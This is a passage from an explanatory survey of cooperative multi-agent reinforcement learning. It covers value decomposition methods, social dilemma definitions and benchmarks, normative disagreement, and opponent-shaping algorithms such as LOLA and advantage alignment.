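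Laziness and free riding therefore need different solutions. The lazy robot needs practice and a better estimate of what its own work could add. A free rider is already playing its best response, and better information would only help it find that response sooner, so it needs a different incentive. One way to change the incentive is to give both players the total reward, so that contributing alongside a contributor earns 6 rather than 4. But each player's reward then also reflects the other's work, which makes credit assignment harder and may produce lazy agents instead of free riders.

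### Centralized training for decentralized execution

Many methods for shared-reward teams use more information during training than the agents will have afterwards. In a simulator, the training program can use the full state and every agent's observations and actions, but after training each agent must act on its own history. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces this idea to planning for Dec-POMDPs and, before that, to team decision theory in the 1950s. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the idea.

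The arrangement can also be used when agents have mixed motives, but it requires someone with access to all the agents. If the two harvesting robots belong to different farmers, at least one farmer would have to let an outsider see their robot's observations and adjust its policy. The three methods below also use the shared reward in their calculations.

### VDN

Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced, estimate the team's value as a sum with one term per agent:

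Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

Each term in the sum depends only on one agent's history and action. Training moves the sum, Q_tot, towards r + γ max Q_tot(**h**′, **a**′), where r is the team's reward and **h**′ and **a**′ are the next joint history and joint action. From the team's reward alone, the network learns to divide the value among the agents in a way that makes the sum accurate. After training, each agent takes the action that maximizes its own term. These choices together also maximize the sum, because no agent's action affects another agent's term.

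If the players in the prisoner's dilemma share the total, it can be written exactly as a sum of one value per player. With a value of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, the sums are 6, 4 and 2, which match the totals in the table. Each player then cooperates without needing to know what the other will do.

Sunehag and colleagues compared VDN with independent learners and central controllers on seven two-player tasks, and the versions with value decomposition did much better. In Fetch, the team earns 3 points when a player picks up an item and 5 when it delivers one. Although both players received every reward, after training each player's term rose mainly before that player's own pickups and deliveries. In the version of Fetch with a single corridor, though, VDN still had the lazy-agent problem unless the researchers gave both players the same network weights.

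A sum can't represent the climbing game. If all nine cells count equally, the least-squares sum gives (A, A) a value of −9.2 instead of 11, and (C, C) a value of 8.8 instead of 5. Agents that followed it would play C, which also has the highest simple average.

VDN relies on a shared reward because its training target contains a single r. With separate rewards, a designer could use their sum as r, but the policies would then be trained to maximize the total reward rather than each owner's. In the prisoner's dilemma, an owner could replace a cooperating policy with one that defects and receive 4 instead of 3. If each term in VDN's sum instead predicted its own agent's reward, the sum would be useless. Against a randomly acting co-player, cooperation averages 1.5 and defection 2.5, so both agents would defect.

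### QMIX

QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that individual choices can maximize the team's value without the values having to add up. It is enough that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

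The function f is a "mixing network" whose weights can't be negative. A second network sets those weights from the full state s, so how the values combine can change with the state. Training again uses a target with one team reward r. The agents don't need the mixing network once training is over.

Suppose two robots earn 1 if both lift a crate and 0 otherwise. No sum can match this, because a robot's lifting adds 1 to the reward if the other lifts and nothing if it doesn't. A monotonic function can, because lifting never makes the result worse. But it can't represent games in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment, such as the climbing game, where A is the best reply to A and B is the best reply to B. In tests by Papoudakis and colleagues, VDN and QMIX both averaged 175 in that game.

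QMIX's monotonic condition also fails if each agent's value predicts its own reward and those rewards conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, correct predictions are higher for defection, so the mixing network could never rank cooperation above defection, even though cooperating raises the total reward. If the agents share that total as their reward, their individual values can be higher for cooperation.

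### COMA

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), from Foerster and colleagues, use the idea behind the difference reward without a default action. Each agent has a policy network, the actor. During training, one central critic estimates Q(s, **a**), the team's return after joint action **a** in state s. COMA compares this estimate with the average over the actions that agent i might have taken, while the others' actions stay fixed:

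Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (aᵢ′, **a**₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions aᵢ′. Training makes actions with a positive Aᵢ more likely.

Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma share the total and currently cooperate half the time. If one cooperates and the other defects, both receive 4, which doesn't tell either of them whether its own choice helped. COMA separates the two cases:

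- For the cooperator, the total would have been 4 or 2 depending on its own choice, an average of 3. Its score is 4 − 3 = +1.
- For the defector, the total would have been 6 or 4, an average of 5. Its score is 4 − 5 = −1.

Du and colleagues explain that when agents have separate rewards, each needs its own critic rather than a shared one. The formula still applies, but it now measures how an agent's action affects that agent's own reward. In the example, the cooperator scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the defector scores 4 − 3.5 = +0.5, so accurate credit trains both players to defect.

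COMA doesn't solve the climbing game either. At (B, B), it evaluates a switch to A with the co-player's action held at B, which gives −30. Foerster and colleagues prove only that, under standard assumptions, COMA converges to a locally optimal policy. In their experiments, it clearly beat other actor-critic methods. But Papoudakis and colleagues found it among the weakest of nine algorithms on most tasks, and attributed this to noisy estimates of Aᵢ.

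### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

For several years, researchers tested such methods on small tasks of their own design, which made results hard to compare. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a common benchmark, usually called SMAC, based on battles in the video game StarCraft II. In its 14 scenarios, teams of 2 to 27 units fight an army controlled by the game's built-in program. Each unit is controlled by a separate agent, which sees only what is within a fixed distance of the unit. By default, the agents share a reward for damage, kills and victory, and the main measure of success is the percentage of battles won.

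SMAC helped establish the narrow meaning of "cooperative" as the working standard. Samvelyan and colleagues define its tasks as Dec-POMDPs with one team reward and call them "fully cooperative", although every scenario is a battle. The label applies only to the learning agents, because the enemy follows fixed rules and counts as part of the environment.

They give two reasons for choosing such tasks. Many practical systems have a single user who can set the overall goal, such as reducing traffic, and general-sum games are harder to evaluate because an agent's score depends on which opponents it meets. A win rate against a fixed enemy avoids that difficulty, but it doesn't show how well the units would do with partners they hadn't trained with.

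Which method performs best depends on the task. Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX beat independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA on SMAC. Papoudakis and colleagues also tested a simulated warehouse in which robots receive a reward only for completed deliveries. In one version with four robots, QMIX earned 0.3 and MAPPO, an actor-critic method with a central critic, earned 49.4. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that value decomposition methods such as QMIX need frequent rewards to learn from.

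Researchers still used shared-reward tests in 2025 and 2026, including the oldest ones. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the climbing and penalty games alongside Level-Based Foraging, in which some food items are too heavy for one agent to collect. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game to test how quickly algorithms learn and whether they can escape a second-best outcome.

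## Cooperation when interests conflict

When each agent has its own reward, researchers must first decide which behaviour to call cooperation. Most definitions build on one that social scientists use for games with two players and two actions.

### Greed and fear

Four payoffs describe a symmetric game of that size. Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

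1. R > P, so mutual cooperation is better for a player than mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation is better for a player than cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S, so the pair earns more when both cooperate than when one exploits the other.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the same conditions and describes 2R > T + S as a preference of the group and the others as preferences of an individual. Without the group condition, players might do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. If T were 7 instead of 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, two players who took turns would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

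Three standard games meet all four conditions, for different reasons:

| | R | S | T | P | 2R and T + S | Greed | Fear | Equilibria without randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 > 4 | yes | yes | both defect |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 > 5 | yes | no | exactly one defects |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 > 3 | no | yes | both cooperate, or both defect |

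In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Driving straight is best if the other driver swerves, but if neither does, they crash, which is the worst result for both. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch hares alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other is sure to do the same, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing.

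Expecting the co-player to cooperate is a reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt but a reason to defect in Chicken. Let p be the probability that the co-player cooperates. In Chicken, cooperating earns 1 + 2p on average and defecting earns 4p, so cooperating is better only if p is below 1/2. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4p and defecting earns 1 + 2p, so cooperating is better only if p is above 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever p is. A believable promise to cooperate would therefore be enough to bring about cooperation in the Stag Hunt, but it would make defection more attractive in Chicken.

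The Stag Hunt is the closest of the three to a shared-reward game such as the climbing game, because both players rank mutual cooperation first. Their rewards still differ elsewhere in the table. A hunter who abandons the stag lowers their own reward by 1 and their partner's by 4.

### From single moves to whole policies

Someone who fishes a lake for a season doesn't make one choice between cooperating and defecting. They decide every day how long to stay out, they see some of what the other boats are doing, and they can overfish a little or a lot. Leibo and colleagues argued in 2017 that payoff tables leave out all of this, and they proposed a model that keeps the same conflict of motives. Their sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game, a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies. To find out whether a game qualifies, a researcher

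1. chooses a measure of social behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks others;
2. sets two thresholds, and counts policies below the lower one as cooperative and policies above the higher one as defecting;
3. plays cooperative and defecting policies against each other in every combination and averages the returns;
4. treats those averages as R, S, T and P and checks the four conditions.

Leibo and colleagues call the matrix of these averages an empirical payoff matrix. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the matrix meets the conditions for at least one starting state. Policies between the thresholds get no label.

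### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tried the method on two small grid games. Both agents were independent learners, each with its own deep Q-network.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and an apple reappears some time after an agent takes it. Either agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so an agent benefits from it only by having the apples to itself. The researchers measured defection by how often an agent fired while both were in play. They varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removal was long, and seldom when apples were plentiful or removal was brief.

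To build the payoff matrices, the researchers took peaceful policies from the mild settings and aggressive ones from the harsh settings and matched them against each other. Most of the settings that met the four conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed is the wish to remove a rival and take every apple. Fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents tend to knock each other out in turn, so each gets some.

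In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves hunting a moving prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. Here the researchers measured defection by how often a wolf captured the prey alone. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the radius was wider. Some pairs met first and then chased the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Depending on the settings, the empirical payoff matrix was that of a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

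When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. The payoff matrices alone don't explain this difference, since both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers explain it by what an agent has to learn. In Gathering, a peaceful agent can collect apples almost without regard to the other, while an aggressive one has to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler than hunting together, which requires keeping track of a partner. The larger network made the harder behaviour easier to learn, and the harder behaviour was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

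The comparison covered only two network sizes, so it doesn't support a general rule about how more capable agents behave. It does show that a payoff matrix can be too coarse to predict what agents will learn. Other changes to the agents had similar effects on defection in both games. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more, probably because in Gathering the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less.

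### More than two players

A payoff table for N players who each cooperate or defect needs 2ᴺ cells, or 128 for seven players. The economist Schelling used a simpler picture in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). His opening example is hockey players who go without helmets, partly because many of them think a helmet puts its wearer at a disadvantage. A Schelling diagram has two lines, which show one player's payoff when x of the others cooperate. C(x) is the payoff if that player cooperates, and D(x) is the payoff if it defects. With two players, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are R, S, T and P.

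The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 extends easily to five players. Each starts with 1 and may pay it to give the other four 0.75 each, so that

C(x) = 0.75x and D(x) = 1 + 0.75x.

The defector's line is always 1 higher than the cooperator's, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. When they all defect, each gets D(0) = 1, but each would have gotten C(4) = 3 if they had all cooperated.

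Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used such diagrams to define a sequential social dilemma for any number of players. In the notation above, a game qualifies if

- C(N − 1) > D(0), so all do better if all cooperate than if all defect;
- C(N − 1) > C(0), so a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors;
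- D(x) > C(x) when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

The list has no counterpart to 2R > T + S, so a game can qualify even if the group earns most when some of its members defect.

Hughes and colleagues also call a dilemma "intertemporal" if defecting gives the highest return over the next few steps whatever the others do. Defecting in such a game raises a learner's reward at once and lowers it only much later, so the learner faces a problem of credit assignment over time as well as a conflict of interest.

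A Schelling diagram treats the players as interchangeable, but they often differ. One robot may pick faster than another or start closer to the fruit. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies dilemmas with such differences and draws a separate pair of lines for each agent.

### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Hughes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dilemma for larger groups. In a public goods dilemma, individuals give something up to provide a resource that everyone can use. In a commons dilemma, individuals gain by using up a shared resource. Researchers repeatedly study the same two games, one of each kind.

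Clean Up is the public goods dilemma. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. Waste keeps building up in a river elsewhere on the map, which slows apple growth and eventually stops it. In the 2018 version, growth stops once waste covers 40% of the river, and the game starts beyond that point, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. An agent at the river can't pick apples, and the apples its work produces go to whoever is in the orchard. According to Willis and colleagues, the standard seven-player game produces waste faster than one agent can remove it.

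Commons Harvest, the commons dilemma, began as a laboratory experiment with people, and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) brought it into MARL. There is no river to clean, and agents only have to hold back. In the version that Guo and colleagues built for *SocialJax*, these are the chances of regrowth for each number of apples within two cells:

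| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

The average wait applies only while the number of apples nearby stays the same. An agent that takes one apple from a group of three makes regrowth there five times slower for everyone.

A Schelling diagram for such a game requires both cooperators and defectors. Hughes and colleagues produced them partly by restricting what agents could do. They stopped some agents from picking apples where apples were sparse, and took away other agents' ability to clean. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues instead used agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual rewards as defectors. They mixed the two in different numbers and averaged their returns over 30 episodes.

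All three layouts of Commons Harvest showed fear, meaning that an agent did better by defecting if some of the others defected. If all the others cooperated, it did better by cooperating too. In this respect the game resembles a Stag Hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma. In the open layout, a single defector was enough to hurt everyone badly by taking the last apple in each patch. In a layout with two separate rooms, it took more than one, because a defector that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

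In Clean Up, the motive to defect was greed. No apples grew until at least three agents cleaned, but once enough others were cleaning, an agent earned more by staying in the orchard. These payoffs are closer to Chicken, in which the best reply to a cooperator is to defect.

The payoffs a designer writes into a game don't determine which motive its diagram will show. In *SocialJax*'s Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and then confront each other. The payoff table for a confrontation (R = 3, S = −1, T = 5, P = 1) gives agents both motives, greed and fear, but the diagram for the whole game shows mainly greed.

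A newer set of diagrams puts Commons Harvest in a different class. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended both games with rules that the agents had to discover, such as which colour and ripeness of apple gave the most reward. The players were language models, and for the diagrams all five ran on GPT-6 Luna. The researchers made cooperators by prompting agents to care about the group's total more than their own score, and defectors by prompting them to care only about their own score. The extended Clean Up again had greed without fear. In the extended Commons Harvest, defecting gave a higher reward no matter how many others cooperated, so the game had both motives, like the prisoner's dilemma. Since the rules, the agents and the way of making cooperators had all changed, the comparison can't show which change put Commons Harvest in a different class.

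### Where cooperation begins

The choice of cooperators matters because the inequalities can't reveal whether the labels are sensible. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, which forces the researcher to set thresholds. A variant of the prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on them. Let two players start with 1 each, and let each give away any share c of it, which is worth 3c to the other. Three possible policies are to give nothing, a fifth or everything:

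| Labels | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a fifth is cooperation, giving nothing is defection | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Giving everything is cooperation, giving a fifth is defection | 3 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Both rows meet all four conditions, with both greed and fear present, so the conditions don't determine which labelling to use. Two players who each give a fifth are cooperating under the first labelling and defecting under the second. To interpret a report that agents "learned to cooperate", readers need to know where the researchers drew the line between cooperation and defection.

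In some games, the way a resource grows suggests where to draw the line between cooperation and defection. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) has language-model agents harvest from a common stock, and sets the threshold at the largest harvest that still lets the stock recover as fully as possible. For example, if a stock of 100 doubles each round up to a limit of 100, the group can take 50. Policies that aim for this level count as cooperative, and policies that take more on average count as defecting. The resource's growth determines the threshold, but only because the researchers chose recovery of the stock as their standard.

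In other games, a sensible measure of cooperation can mislead when applied to one agent at a time. Cleaning is the obvious sign of cooperation in Clean Up, but a good team may divide the work. In the successful groups that Hughes and colleagues trained, two of the five agents regularly cleaned a lot. Judging each agent by the number of tiles it cleaned would misclassify some of their teammates as defectors.

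*OpenSocialJax* uses the total amount of cleaning to help distinguish free riding from specialization. In teams of five copies of one language model, cleaning usually became concentrated among fewer agents over repeated trials, which could mean either. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 kept both their total cleaning and their returns high, as one would expect from specialists. Teams of GPT-6 Sol and of three other models cleaned less and had lower returns, as one would expect from free riders.

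Too much restraint can also look like cooperation. In all three Commons Harvest layouts in *SocialJax*, agents trained to put others' rewards ahead of their own left more apples on the map than agents with a common reward. But they earned less, because they passed up apples they could safely have picked.

One alternative is to judge the group's result rather than label individual policies. Willis and colleagues train a group with a shared reward to maximize its total, then count any other group as fully cooperating if its total is about as high. This avoids having to set a threshold for behaviour, but the benchmark depends on how well the first group was trained. If lazy agents lower that group's total, another group could match it and still fall well short of what was possible.

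*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) also defines a social dilemma without labels. It counts a Markov game as a social dilemma if the game's "price of anarchy" exceeds 1. The price of anarchy is normally the highest possible total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium, so it is 6/2 = 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. On its own, this test doesn't distinguish conflict from poor coordination. The climbing game has a price of anarchy of at least 11/7, so it would count as a social dilemma even though its agents share one reward and have no reason to defect.

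### Agreeing on which outcome to reach

If everyone accepts the labels "cooperate" and "defect" and every agent is willing to cooperate, there is little left to discuss in the prisoner's dilemma, since any rule that treats the players alike would pick mutual cooperation. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argues that research on mixed motives has relied too much on games like this, with one cooperative outcome that all can accept. An earlier draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues), places the games Gathering and Wolfpack in the same group.

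Their main example is a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together and must choose separately which one to attend. If they choose differently, both get 0. Otherwise the payoffs depend on the version:

| | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure coordination** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Symmetric** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Asymmetric** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

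In every version, attending either concert together is an equilibrium, and neither equilibrium is better for both players than the other. In the pure coordination version, the players don't mind which concert they attend together. In the symmetric version, they prefer different concerts, but choosing by a coin toss that both can see gives each an average payoff of 2.5, and every impartial rule selects this solution.

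The asymmetric version has no such obvious compromise. Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 against 4. Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. A coin toss between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximizes the product of the two players' average payoffs, a standard proposed by John Nash. Each of these rules is impartial, and people could reasonably defend any of them. Stastny and colleagues call it "normative disagreement" when principals, the people or organisations behind the agents, have trained them to follow incompatible rules.

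This game isn't a social dilemma, because a player who breaks an agreement and goes to the other concert alone gets 0 and so gains nothing. Cooperation can still fail without greed or fear, and a researcher who looked only for those motives would miss such failures.

The experiments in the draft measured how badly agents can do when they pursue different ideas of the common good. The researchers trained a learning form of tit-for-tat, which cooperates until it detects a defection, on repeated rounds of the asymmetric game. Some agents learned to maximize the total and others to avoid unequal results. Agents from different training runs did well together if they followed the same rule. Pairs maximizing the total averaged 3.87 and 0.97 per round, and pairs avoiding inequality got 2 each. When agents with different rules met, both got 0, the worst result the game allows, even though each was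 pursuing a defensible idea of the common good.

Agents trained with a second method, which had no explicit rule, had a similar problem. Pairs that had trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34, while pairs from separate runs averaged about half as much, 1.30 and 0.70. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, agents from separate runs of this method cooperated without difficulty.

Agents can also mistake disagreement for defection. In one game in the 2021 paper, two players collect coins. Some coins require both players and benefit one of them more, while others are for one player alone. An agent that cares about equality may think it fair for the worse-off player to take some of the solo coins. A partner that wants the highest total reward treats this as defection and punishes it, because the two agents draw the line between cooperation and defection in different places.

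Stastny and colleagues found that agents did better if they could accept more than one rule and switch when their partner was following another. But an agent that is known to be flexible invites others to insist. The draft gives the payoffs for the asymmetric game when each player announces in advance which rules it will accept:

| | Player 2 accepts either rule | Player 2 insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
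| **Player 1 accepts either rule** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on the highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gains by insisting if the other is flexible, but loses if the other insists too. These are the incentives of Chicken, where being flexible corresponds to swerving. The games are small, and the agents knew each other's rewards, which separate owners may have good reason to hide. In the pure coordination game, where both players want the same thing, flexibility carries no such risk, because an agent that accepts either concert gets 1 whichever one the other insists on.

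## How self-interested learners come to cooperate

The methods proposed for getting agents with separate rewards to cooperate differ most in what they do to each agent's reward. Some leave it unchanged and rely on repeated play, or on learning rules that take into account that the co-player is also learning. Others add moves to the game, such as signing a contract or paying a co-player. A third group changes the reward inside the agent, so that the agent no longer maximizes the reward the game gives. When agents have different owners, an owner may welcome a better learning rule but has less reason to accept a different goal.

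### Reciprocity in repeated play

Defecting always earns more in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but if the game repeats, defecting today can cost the defector tomorrow. Suppose the co-player cooperates until the first time anyone defects, then defects forever. A player facing this strategy can compare two plans:

1. Cooperating in every round earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).
2. Defecting now earns 4 once. From then on the co-player defects, and the best reply is to defect too, for 1 a round. The total is 4 + γ/(1 − γ).
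3. Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, so γ must be at least 1/3.

At γ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting 13, but at γ = 0.2, cooperating earns only 3.75 and defecting 4.25. γ can also represent the probability of another round, so the players need at least a one-in-three chance of meeting again to sustain cooperation. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

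Tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy, cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. It has the same threshold in this game. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, which is no better than a steady 3 if γ is at least 1/3.

Nobody has to impose reciprocity on the owners, because each player can retaliate on its own. But the players must be able to recognize each other and see what the other did. They also can't know which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, so neither would have anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first.

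Reciprocity makes cooperation an equilibrium, but permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of γ, and learners tend to end up there. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of "naive learners", which treat the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. The payoffs were −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting and −3 for being exploited. With these payoffs, reciprocity can sustain cooperation if γ is at least 1/2. Although γ was 0.96, the pairs averaged −1.98 per round, close to the payoff for mutual defection. A learner has no reason to cooperate with a co-player that hasn't yet learned to reciprocate, so while neither has learned to reciprocate, both learn to defect.

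### Learning that allows for the co-player's learning

Foerster and colleagues' alternative, LOLA, gives the agent a reason to become a reciprocator. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, V₁ and V₂ the two expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The update for agent 1 follows in four steps:

1. A naive learner moves its parameters by δ∇₁V₁, where δ is its step size.
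2. A LOLA agent assumes that the co-player is about to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. It tries to maximize its return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
3. For a small step, this return is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.
4. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as fixed, gives the change in agent 1's parameters: δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The added term combines how much agent 1 gains from a change in the co-player's policy with how much agent 1 can affect the direction of that change.

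In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, this term is zero. If the players cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the co-player's return is V₂ = 1 − p₂ + 3p₁. The co-player loses 1 by cooperating whatever p₁ is, so agent 1 can't influence what the co-player learns.

Repetition changes this. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability c after the co-player has cooperated and d after it has defected, while the co-player cooperates with the same probability p₂ in every round. The co-player's discounted average reward then changes with p₂ at the rate −1 + 3γ(c − d). LOLA's extra term pushes c up and d down, because agent 1 gains when the co-player cooperates more. If the assumed step η is large enough to outweigh the immediate loss of reward from cooperating, agent 1 moves towards tit-for-tat, where c = 1 and d = 0. The co-player then gains by cooperating if γ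 exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as before.

In the original experiments, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for two naive learners. Foerster and colleagues classed 81% of the LOLA agents' play as tit-for-tat. The result surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on such episodes.

An agent's owner would also have had a reason to switch from naive learning to LOLA without being told to. In a separate comparison, the switch raised the agent's average reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent.

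LOLA uses the co-player's parameters, which another owner is unlikely to disclose. An agent can instead estimate them from the co-player's behaviour, but this worked less well when Foerster and colleagues tested it in the Coin Game. In this game, an agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they had access to the parameters, compared with about 60% when they used estimates. Naive learners collected coins of both colours indiscriminately.

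LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" and makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Other successors tried to make the updates more stable. *LOQA* (2024) instead shapes the co-player's behaviour by influencing the co-player's estimates of what each action is worth, so the agent no longer has to simulate the co-player's parameter updates.

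### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a small change in ordinary policy-gradient learning. Such methods use an action's advantage, A, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average in that state. Duque and colleagues assume that the co-player favours actions with higher expected returns, and replace agent 1's advantage at step t with

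A₁(t) + βγ [ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) ] A₂(t),

where the sum covers all earlier steps k, A₂ is the co-player's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. If agent 1 has been doing better than expected, the bracket is positive, and actions that help the co-player become more likely. If agent 1 has been doing worse, they become less likely.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for the co-player, and βγ is 0.5. After good experiences that add up to +2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so agent 1 learns to cooperate. After bad experiences that add up to −2, the modified advantage is −4. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played much like tit-for-tat.

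The method also works in larger games. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* gives the formula for more players, which has one product for each co-player. In Commons Harvest, Duque and colleagues placed five copies of a trained agent with two exploiters. The best of ten advantage-alignment agents scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0, and no other method scored above 0.94. The best agent's score is only weak evidence of how reliably training succeeds.

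Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, give a better idea of reliability. Every language model they trained with ordinary reinforcement learning moved towards greedy play. With advantage alignment, one model learned in most runs to cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against defectors, but in two of eight runs it learned to play greedily. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents averaged a reward of 2.96 per round with advantage alignment and 1.0 without it. When the researchers froze a successful agent and trained a new one against it to maximise the new agent's own reward, the new agent learned to cooperate.

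During training, the formula requires the co-player's advantages, and so information about its rewards, which rival owners may withhold or misreport. One developer could instead train an agent against copies of itself, as Piche and colleagues did, and then release it, since the finished policy doesn't need this information. But Duque and colleagues' proof that their update preserves Nash equilibria also applies to mutual defection, so once both agents always defect, the added term doesn't push them towards cooperation.

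### From extortion to cooperation

Two agents can end up cooperating even when each tries to steer the other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could observe a co-player over many episodes and so see it learn. Against naive learners, these agents turned to extortion, making cooperation the co-player's best option while keeping most of the gain.

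In the running example, an extorter might cooperate 60% of the time after its co-player cooperates and never after its co-player defects. A co-player that always cooperates gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per round, and the extorter gets 3.4. The co-player would get only about 1 by always defecting, so a patient learner cooperates despite the unequal payoffs.

When two extorters meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and in the experiments both gradually reached full cooperation. But learning-aware agents trained only with each other kept defecting. They needed naive learners in the group, because an agent can discover that its behaviour changes what others do later only by playing with co-players that visibly learn. Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's success in the same way. When LOLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, the naive learner it models still resembles the real LOLA co-player,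 so the agent learns both to shape a learner and to cooperate with another shaper. When it looks many steps ahead, both agents try to extort each other and their rewards fall.

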